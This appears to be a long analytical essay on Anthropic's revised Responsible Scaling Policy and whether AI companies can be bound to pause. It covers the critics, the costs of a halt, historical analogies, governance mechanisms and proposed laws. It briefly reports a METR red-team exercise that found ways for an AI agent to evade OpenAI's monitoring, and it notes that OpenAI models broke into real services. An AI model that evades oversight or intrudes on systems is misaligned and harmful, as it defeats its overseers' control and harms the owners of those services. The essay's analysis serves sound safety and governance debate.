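In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause and kept a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations. It stopped listing the safeguards it would need for future levels of ability, and turned protection against state-backed hackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with a high standard that it could lower if competitors were careless, but now starts with a lower one that it raises if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

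The rewrite also left out radiological and nuclear weapons. It left out cyberattacks too, which the old policy had listed only as a danger to keep under review. Six weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws. A company can evidently act on a danger its policy doesn't list, but the omission also supports Karnofsky's view that the right rules are hard to write in advance.

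Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of public document. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The goals include finding more weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them, and proposing laws that become stricter as the risk grows. Anthropic grades its own progress, and in April it announced that it had met two goals by launching some ambitious security research and finishing an internal report on how long it keeps data. Both goals were fairly easy to meet, and it replaced the first with more detailed ones.

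The other is the Risk Report, which covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, whereas earlier documents accompanied the release of a particular model. In it, Anthropic has to say how high it thinks the overall risk is, whether the benefits justify it, and which of its goals it missed. In April, Anthropic strengthened this part of the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers.

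According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on open reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a threshold that could halt development, the danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Risk Reports describe the level of risk, but Anthropic can publish an alarming one and continue development.

### Karnofsky's defence

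Karnofsky wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of policies like Anthropic's. When he worked with METR on the idea in 2023, he wanted to give companies an urgent reason to improve their safeguards, give governments tested practices they could turn into law, and build more agreement about the risks. None of this required an unbreakable promise, because a company that had publicly set itself a standard would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it.

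But these were the aims of Karnofsky and his collaborators, and he didn't work at Anthropic when it wrote version 1.0. The company itself had singled out the promise to pause when it described the policy to the British government.

His evidence from inside Anthropic is more persuasive. He thinks the policy worked well when it set an ambitious but achievable goal. Strong filters against biological weapons needed help from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have built such good ones without a public promise. The results on security were mixed. The company put a lot of work into protecting its model weights, including limiting how much data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected many ordinary weaknesses as a result.

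He expected the next level to be worse, because he saw no way to meet its standard of security against state-backed hackers in time without pausing, perhaps for years. RAND had described its own highest security level as "currently not possible". Staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away.

Anthropic's 2023 commitments are awkward for Karnofsky's defence. The company warned then that higher levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs", and promised to pause if it couldn't keep up. It was in exactly that situation when it found that the safeguards were out of reach.

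His better argument is that a pause in that situation would have done no good. He thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that stopped alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. He also thought a company might have more influence over a regulated slowdown if it was winning the race than if it had dropped out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

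A rigid promise could therefore force Anthropic to do the wrong thing. Karnofsky accepted that it might one day be right for the company to pause alone, and had written a private document about when that would be. But so much would depend on the evidence and the politics at the time that he didn't trust anyone to describe the right circumstances in advance.

The politics changed quickly. By September Amodei was asking for a slowdown, and the heads of competing companies supported him. This fits Karnofsky's point that nobody can predict the circumstances well enough to write good rules for them. But it also means Anthropic abandoned its promise partly because of a political climate that had changed about seven months later.

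### What critics thought Anthropic had promised

Many critics didn't want Anthropic to keep the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to drop it. He still wanted Anthropic to answer for breaking a promise. He said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

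The pseudonymous commenter aysja wrote that many people had relied on the promise and made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he was surprised by how few critics could say who had promised what or who had acted on it.

Ruben Bloom recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that he could worry less because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Bloom said that after Anthropic abandoned that idea, the policy became the new reason to trust it. Anthropic may never have formally promised to stay behind the frontier, but Mowshowitz also had the impression that it would, and he thinks the company should have corrected that impression.

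Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments might have accepted stricter ones. Drake Thomas of Anthropic disputed parts of this. He said the early promises were meant to help turn such rules into law by showing that they worked at companies, but conceded that this had failed. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He also admitted that the company and many of its employees, including him, had made the promises sound far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and said this deserved criticism. Because Thomas supported the rewrite, his admission is some of the best evidence for the critics.

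In 2023 someone complained online that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, or for how long. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the promise, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy". He also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force Anthropic to pause. He now says he meant only that the policy made the conditions clear, not that they would never change. Thomas agrees that critics have taken the comment out of context.

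Hubinger is right that version 1.0 stated the conditions. But the complaint was about when Anthropic would actually pause, and his answer gave no sign that the company might change the conditions instead. He also says that the case he made for such policies in a 2023 post depended on governments turning them into law. He now thinks this is extremely unlikely, so he advises people to put less faith in that case.

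Karnofsky's writing from the time mostly agrees with what he says today. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he presented these policies as a way to build broad agreement on pausing under certain conditions, which would make regulation easier. In a 2024 report on if-then commitments, he defined them as promises to delay a model "if needed". The definition didn't mention competitors, but later in the report he suggested an escape clause for a company whose less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky was always clear with him.

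So Anthropic had come close to presenting the policy as an unconditional promise to pause even if others did not, though Karnofsky had not. In version 3.0, the company describes the old policy as a commitment made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description overlooks the 2024 escape clause, but the critics had understood the policy the same way.

### Was it a commitment at all?

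Habryka argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. In his view, a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea when the time came, a condition the policy never stated. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could not change the policy at will, since he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and it took a year.

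The slow process made the promise harder to abandon, but it also kept outsiders from knowing that the promise might be withdrawn. According to Thomas, many employees could already read early discussions of something like the new policy in January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy that spring, and the second still contained the promise to pause. Outsiders who relied on that promise in 2025 were relying on something people inside the company were already planning to replace. The board hadn't yet decided anything, and companies don't usually publish their drafts, but a company that wants people to trust its promises could at least tell them when it is seriously considering withdrawing one.

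Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for changing the policy openly and before the promise became inconvenient, instead of on the eve of a release. But he thinks the company should stop using the word "commitment" for things it merely intends to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, was harsher. As far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to later do something safe but expensive had gone back on it "as soon as the bill comes due". OpenAI is at least a partial exception, because in August 2026 it delayed Astra under a rule it had written more than a year before.

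### Would Anthropic have paused anyway?

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, thought the rewrite made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government action. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They expected a much weaker reaction if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and still released the model.

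They were less worried than other critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the escape clause had made its promises conditional. They valued the information about internal models and thought the Roadmap made it easier to judge whether the company's plans were realistic.

But they also thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its competitors. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, for example, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. They also argued that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should have pressed harder for regulation. I.M.J. McInnis, another commenter, went further and partly blamed Amodei for the lack of political will that Anthropic cited, because he had often dismissed the idea of a pause in his essays.

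Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The old policy had a similar threshold, which, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic already interpreted as two years of progress in one year. Most people understood the policy to require security against state-backed hackers for any model above that threshold. If the old policy had still been in force in November 2026, Anthropic would probably have had to provide that security, stop training more capable models, or publicly use its escape clause. Instead it chose a six-week delay, partly to improve security.

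The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic has since reworded the threshold and its finding depended on a forecast about future models. Under the old rules, it would also have had a strong reason not to announce the finding. But rewriting the rules seems to have made a practical difference, because it spared Anthropic from choosing between a long halt and publicly admitting that it was lowering its standards.

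Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would go ahead with almost any model unless the danger was obvious. He promised to publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period and was significantly set back by it. A six-week pause is probably too short to meet that condition.

### Did other companies follow?

Many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund feared that some would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs without becoming more open. Karnofsky saw little to lose, since he didn't believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly unilaterally. He hoped others would copy the Risk Reports and Roadmaps.

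OpenAI doesn't seem to have followed Anthropic in giving up its promise to pause. OpenAI's voluntary framework still includes the promise, and in August 2026 it helped delay Astra by a few weeks. This is better than Williams and Freund feared, and the delay is a small piece of evidence against Karnofsky's prediction.

Escape clauses may have spread earlier. OpenAI published its clause about less careful competitors in April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its own. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or the two companies may have responded separately to the same competition. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has weakened its policy since February 2026. If one has, it would be hard to tell whether it followed Anthropic's example or would have done so anyway.

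## Would a company stop when stopping is costly, and what could bind it?

A company can sincerely promise to stop and still not want to when the time comes. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one when it is made but no longer the best when it has to be carried out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain should announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, the government will want to protect them. People can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

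A promise to pause has a similar weakness, because most of its benefits come early and most of its costs come late. Suppose the promise brings a company $5 billion worth of trust and recruits, and keeping it will cost $3 billion. Making the promise and keeping it would leave the company $2 billion better off than never making it. But when the time comes to stop, the company already has the $5 billion, so it will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than $3 billion, or if somebody else makes the decision. If the company has grown tenfold in the meantime, stopping might cost $30 billion, and breaking the promise would have to cost more than that. These figures are invented, but the problem would get worse as the company grew even if the figures were different.

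Even a company that cares about everyone else can face this problem. Under the rule given earlier, the more a needless halt would cost, the higher the chance of danger must be to justify one. If wrongly carrying on would do $10 trillion of harm and a needless halt would cost $1 billion, the company should stop once the chance of danger passes 0.01%. If the halt would cost $70 billion, the company can carry on until the chance reaches 0.7%, although the danger to the public is the same. Much of that $70 billion would go to competitors rather than be lost, so a company that counts all of it is putting its own interests first.

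### What a halt would cost today

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). In the third quarter alone it was about $17 billion. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though the two companies calculate revenue differently.

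Investors expect this growth to continue. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Combs reported in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion.

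OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off its listing until 2027. Its adjusted losses are growing, and the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), judges it still "far off from profitability". OpenAI therefore depends on investors more than Anthropic does, and a long halt could make it hard to raise the next round.

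Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, but it has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing. It can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of this, and must pay that amount whether or not it uses the computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, and Tully expected the sale to take it well over $200 billion. That is still less than half of the $441 billion, so Anthropic needs years of high revenue to cover the rest.

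If Anthropic halted training, it could still use this computing power to serve customers or do safety research. Its revenue might hold up for a while, since customers could keep using its existing models. But if competitors' models kept improving, customers would start to leave, and Anthropic would still owe the payments. A halt to development would also suspend Anthropic's business plan, if Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly. In his reading, the prospectus presents AI that improves AI as the core of that plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

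The people who would decide on a halt also have a lot of their own money at stake. Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. At the offering price, each stake is worth almost $20 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about $4 billion. The pledge reduces their personal interest in the share price, but founders who plan to fund good causes with their shares still have a reason to want the shares to keep their value.

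Success also makes some kinds of pause easier. A company with more than $100 billion in the bank can survive a bad year, which Anthropic could not have done in 2023. It also has more to lose from a catastrophe that destroys its business, though most of the harm would fall on others. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). If insurers could cover it, their premiums would make a company pay for risky decisions as it made them. Without that coverage, the public bears much of the risk without compensation.

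Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. About a month later, Anthropic did delay its next pretraining run on its own, so a company can resist pressure from investors. But Anthropic had just raised a record sum, its shares rose on the news, and the delay was for six weeks.

### An experiment on throwing good money after bad

Psychologists have found that people sometimes invest more in a failing project because they chose it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play a financial executive at a company with falling earnings. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. The others learned that a different executive had already chosen. All of them then saw figures for the next five years, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly. Finally, they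 divided another $20 million between the two.

| Average amount given to the division chosen first | It had done well | It had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Another executive had chosen it | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Students who had made a bad choice gave the failing division 39% more money than students who had inherited one. Staw argued that the first group wanted to justify their original decision, to themselves as well as to others.

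Later results were mixed. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) found little sign of the effect among 365 people in seven comparisons, mostly about marketing decisions. *Continuing Investment under Conditions of Failure* (McCain, 1986) found that the effect didn't last, because people cut their spending as the bad results continued. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) combined several decades of research and found that people responsible for the original decision tended to invest more in it, but only modestly.

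In Staw's experiment, the students could not walk away from the company, and spending more on a struggling division can be sensible. The comparison with AI is also loose, because Anthropic and OpenAI are succeeding commercially and the bad news is about safety. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that people who chose to build dangerous technology will judge the warning signs more leniently than a newcomer would. If so, the person who chose the strategy shouldn't decide whether it has failed. At Anthropic, Amodei chose the strategy and would have a large part in that decision.

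Even a perfectly rational company would have to consider the $441 billion it has yet to pay under its computing contracts. The contracts are therefore a different kind of obstacle from the money Staw's students had already spent, which influenced them even though a perfectly rational person would ignore it.

### Los Alamos and Asilomar

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944. He thought the only good reason to build an atomic bomb was to deter Hitler from using one. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve.

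Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that many were curious whether their calculations were right and wanted to put off debating the bomb's use until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others feared for their careers. He thought most of them had no moral doubts and were content to leave the decisions to others.

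Rotblat had a clear exit condition and acted on it, but nobody else had agreed to it. By his account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said months earlier that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When the original reason for the work disappeared, there were already other reasons to continue. Rotblat also agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he could not persuade any of them to follow. The project tested its first bomb less than seven months after he left.

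Biologists did better in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that made new toxins, resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the researchers it funded.

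The biologists gave up much less than the physicists would have. They put off a few kinds of experiment for about seven months and carried on with their other work. The physicists would have had to stop a wartime project that had cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people. The biologists could also discuss the danger openly, and anyone who refused to pause would have had to answer to colleagues and public funders. Hardly anyone had a commercial interest yet. Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, opened in 1976, after the pause had ended. The biologists also knew they were waiting for precautions that laboratories could adopt.

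Frontier developers have some of the biologists' advantages when they pause to fix a particular fault, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. A halt of unknown length would be more like leaving Los Alamos, because rivals would still be working, the developer would already have spent a great deal, and there would be new reasons to continue if the old ones no longer held.

Asilomar also shows that people can come to see caution as unnecessary when no harm follows. The dangers that Berg and his colleagues feared did not appear, governments relaxed the rules, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted signing it. An AI company that paused in time might face the same criticism.

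### What could bind a company?

To bind a company to a promise, a mechanism must either make breaking the promise worse for the company than keeping it, or give the decision to someone who wouldn't lose by stopping. The table covers the main mechanisms. Most are at Anthropic, which has unusually elaborate arrangements.

| Device | Who can invoke it | Who can undo it | What ignoring it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
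| Reputation | Anyone who sees the breach | Nobody, though people forget | Trust, recruits and perhaps customers |
| Anthropic's safety policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, if those two propose a change | Embarrassment and complaints from staff |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by replacing directors | The founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading | Directors could lose their seats |
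| Founders' 50.1% vote | The co-founders, if most of them agree | It lapses if fewer than three remain for 90 days | Nothing, because it doesn't oblige the founders to stop |
| Staff reports | Any employee | The company, by changing the policy that staff can enforce | An investigation, and sometimes a public notice |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, by publishing | The company, by ending their access | A critical report, or questions about why they left |
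| Legal power to halt | A regulator | Congress or the courts | Penalties set by the law |

#### Reputation

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which angered many people who cared about AI safety. But its revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter, and nine months after the withdrawal it completed the largest share offering in history. Customers buy a model because it is useful, and few follow changes to a company's safety policy. Reputation probably affects recruitment more than sales, since some researchers want to work for a careful company. Even they may stay if they think the alternatives are worse.

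#### Officers, boards and trustees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive must both approve development decisions. This could give the officer a veto, but the policy doesn't cover disagreements between the two, and both work for a company that loses money by stopping.

A board has more authority, but may not be able to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the company agreed to take him back. The crisis had put at risk a planned sale of staff shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. A board that ordered a pause could face a similar revolt, with far more money involved, though this dispute wasn't about a pause.

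OpenAI accepted another check when it restructured in October 2025. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a safety committee of its nonprofit parent can make the company hold back a model, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. This takes part of the decision away from OpenAI's executives. But the power covers releases, and a model can be dangerous before it is released.

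Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so, unlike the founders and staff, they would not lose money from a halt. But the trustees can't halt a training run themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the board would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. That might work for a slow disagreement about strategy, but it is a clumsy way to respond to a dangerous model.

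The trustees would also have to recognise the danger. Lichtenberg lists four of them: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. The trustees could take advice from people who know more about AI, although much of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff.

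Anthropic's founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors chosen by the trust, so public shareholders could not vote out the management if Anthropic stopped training and its share price collapsed. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh profit against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects, so they could defend a costly halt in court. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the public could not use it to make Anthropic stop.

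These arrangements allow the founders to stop but don't compel them to. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes also follow those of the public shareholders. A bitter argument about a pause, when the founders' protection would matter most, could therefore give investors the deciding vote on anything put to a shareholder vote.

#### Staff who report breaches

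Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one recipient of these reports must be an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

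These protections are good, but they can't be much stronger than the policy. An employee can report that Anthropic skipped a required risk assessment, but has no breach to report if the company follows every procedure and still carries on with a dangerous model because a careless competitor is close behind. Under the 2023 policy, that decision could have been a breach.

Staff can also resign or threaten to, which may be their strongest form of pressure because a company can't easily replace its best researchers. They might do this if the company refuses to stop, but those with valuable shares might also do it if the company does stop. OpenAI's board faced such a threat in 2023, when most of the staff said they might quit after it fired Sam Altman, and he returned as CEO within days.

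#### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Amodei wants the law to require the same of every frontier developer.

OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Such a request could matter a lot if the finding concerned a model OpenAI was about to release.

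Evaluators with this kind of access can find things that a company has missed or would prefer not to discuss. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes a three-week test in which two researchers found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors them, although the Hugging Face incident had given it a strong reason to do so anyway.

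METR's embedded evaluators have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour or close it. METR's staff can publish a report, but they can't stop a company that is willing to ignore it and be criticised, and the company can eventually end their access. Embedded evaluators do make it harder to hide a broken promise, which strengthens reputation as a constraint and would strengthen a law.

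#### A law

A regulator doesn't lose revenue when a company stops, and a company can't rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own policy. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

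Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to giving the government power over development itself, by putting government evaluators inside the companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Amodei's outline for legislation also includes a power to block risky training.

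None of the three is law, and delay could defeat their purpose. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have begun until about June 2028, well after the date by which Amodei fears dangerous swarms of agents. A shorter bill that only gave a regulator the power to stop a run might do more good before then than a thorough one.

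A government could also misuse the power to halt training, for example to punish a company for a political disagreement or to extract a concession. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a national security risk. According to Nolan, a district court found in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

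Critics also fear that large companies would shape the rules to keep smaller ones out. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Congress could limit both problems by applying the rules only to the largest developers, requiring published technical reasons for a halt, and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. Training should stay stopped during the appeal, because otherwise a company could resume it just by appealing.

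### Would a looser policy achieve more?

Karnofsky thinks a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible with the least damage to the business, and that it is a mistake to judge one by how tightly it binds a company. He thinks a burdensome rule that achieves little takes safety staff away from more useful work, encourages people to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose, and turns other employees against safety in general.

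His best example is Anthropic's work to stop people from jailbreaking its models to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had to invent better classifiers, and engineers had to build them into every product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies selling the models ran the same classifiers. These people didn't all agree about the danger, but the public goal gave them a reason to cooperate, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work.

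Karnofsky also saw a benefit in Anthropic having to publish an account of its safeguards. When somebody proposed weakening one, a colleague often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Anthropic could still make the change, but it needed a reason it was willing to defend in public. He thinks annoyed managers and poor performance reviews can push people to meet a goal almost as well as a threat to stop training, and with less temptation to distort the evidence.

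But Anthropic did this work under its old policy, which would have required it to hold back its models if it had failed to build adequate safeguards. Karnofsky, who was well placed to see, believes the public goal produced most of the benefit. Someone else could reasonably conclude that busy engineers cooperated because a launch depended on the safeguards.

A fair test would be whether Anthropic can achieve something equally difficult under its new policy, which doesn't require it to stop anything if it misses a goal. The first two goals it reported meeting were too easy to show whether it can.

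Even if Karnofsky is right that flexible goals can produce more safety work while a company keeps developing AI, they don't give the company a reason to stop when that work isn't enough. Congress or the companies could let engineers choose the safeguards but give someone with no financial interest in the company the power to halt training if those safeguards fall short.

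## Does it help if one developer stops and the others go on?

Until a law covers every frontier developer, a company that wants to stop must stop alone or persuade its competitors to join it. Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone because it fears that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that those that paused would lose their ability to do safety research.

### What the argument assumes

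Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause in a close race. A company that is eight months ahead can pause for six and still lead when it restarts. Anthropic accepts this, since its policy requires it to delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead. Amodei thinks the top American companies are usually only a few months apart, so a pause of a few weeks might not change who leads, but a pause of a year almost certainly would.

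The argument also assumes that rivals would continue. Karnofsky wrote in February that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But the fastest remaining company would set the pace, and it wouldn't necessarily be the least careful. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would probably lead, and OpenAI has interrupted its training twice since July. A unilateral stop makes matters worse only if it puts a much less careful company in front or causes the remaining companies to take less care.

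Anthropic's point about safety research applies mainly to long pauses. A company that stops training can still study its existing models, and Amodei says there is much to learn from today's models. After a year or two, though, its researchers would be studying systems that no longer resembled the most dangerous ones, and the company might have lost the revenue that paid for their work.

Whether it helps for one developer to stop depends heavily on its rivals. Suppose, as an invented example, that four companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a fifth, more careful company has a 1% chance. The total risk is about 8.7%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 7.8%. But if the other four become more dangerous without its research and example, stopping no longer reduces the total once each one's risk passes about 2.25%. If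 one of the less careful companies stopped instead, the total would fall to about 6.8%. The companies most willing to stop are probably the more careful ones, whose exit would help least.

The remaining companies could also become safer. In the simplest version of the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where no team knows its own capability or any other team's, going from five teams to four cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 50%. But the teams in that model are alike and do no safety research for one another, so the model leaves out the loss that worries Anthropic.

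### What stopping alone could achieve

A developer that stops no longer creates new danger or speeds up the race. If it was the leader, its competitors will probably slow down a little too.

However, if the leader stopped, its staff and computing power could go to its competitors. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar problem for whole countries in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought a Western pause on large training runs would have ambiguous effects if the world kept producing new AI chips. Developers could use the extra hardware to catch up faster later, and some of the work would move to countries with laxer rules. Anthropic could keep its own computers from its competitors, but it couldn't prevent its researchers from joining them.

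Stopping could also influence governments if, as Williams and Freund argue, it is a credible signal of danger. A signal is credible if it is too expensive to fake. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a company has discovered a grave danger. They expect the company to pause 60% of the time if it has found one and 5% of the time if it hasn't. If it pauses, they should raise their estimate to 75%. But if pausing costs so little that a company with no such discovery would do it 40% of the time for the publicity, they should raise it only to about 27%. By this standard, Anthropic's six-week delay was a weak signal, because the company's shares rose on the day it announced the delay.

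A company that warns of disaster but keeps building AI also sends a signal. When Altman said in November that AI was progressing too fast, Landymore compared the news to a satirical headline and wished there were someone who could do something about it. Officials may conclude that people who were really frightened of a technology would stop building it.

Karnofsky replies that a pause would probably not persuade anyone while the evidence is still ambiguous. He thinks people would mostly see it as crying wolf. An expensive pause proves that the company is worried, but officials could decide that the company is sincere but mistaken. If no disaster followed, they might also pay less attention to its next warning.

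Karnofsky's reply was stronger in February than it is now. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into five real services, and the heads of several competing companies have supported a slowdown, so a company that stopped would look less eccentric. It could also improve its chances by letting outside evaluators publish the evidence that had alarmed it. If that evidence was still ambiguous, though, his objection would still apply.

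### How everyone can continue while the total risk is high

Developers can also justify continuing by arguing that their marginal risk is low. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The terrorist needs only one of them, and the chance of an attack is 10% as long as at least one is on sale. If one company withdraws its model, the chance is still 10%, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to the risk. But if all five withdrew their models, the chance would fall to zero.

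In this example, the first company to sell such a model raises the risk from zero to 10%, and the other four add nothing. Reasoning from marginal risk should therefore deter the first company unless it expects a competitor to release a similar model soon. Anthropic's 2024 escape clause applied even when a competitor was only about to cross a threshold. Under rules like that, two companies could each justify going ahead by pointing to the other's next model, even if neither had crossed the threshold yet.

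Marginal risk is a weaker excuse for continuing when the danger is loss of control, because each company's AI could escape separately. A company that stops therefore removes most of the risk it was adding, as in the example with the 2% and 1% companies.

Anthropic doesn't think companies can solve this problem by themselves. It says its recommendations would probably be best carried out by having third parties oversee every relevant frontier developer and judge whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough. Anthropic suggests this system could also make safety easier, because developers within it would not have to guard their models against theft by one another and could concentrate on outside attackers.

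### Promises to stop if everyone else does

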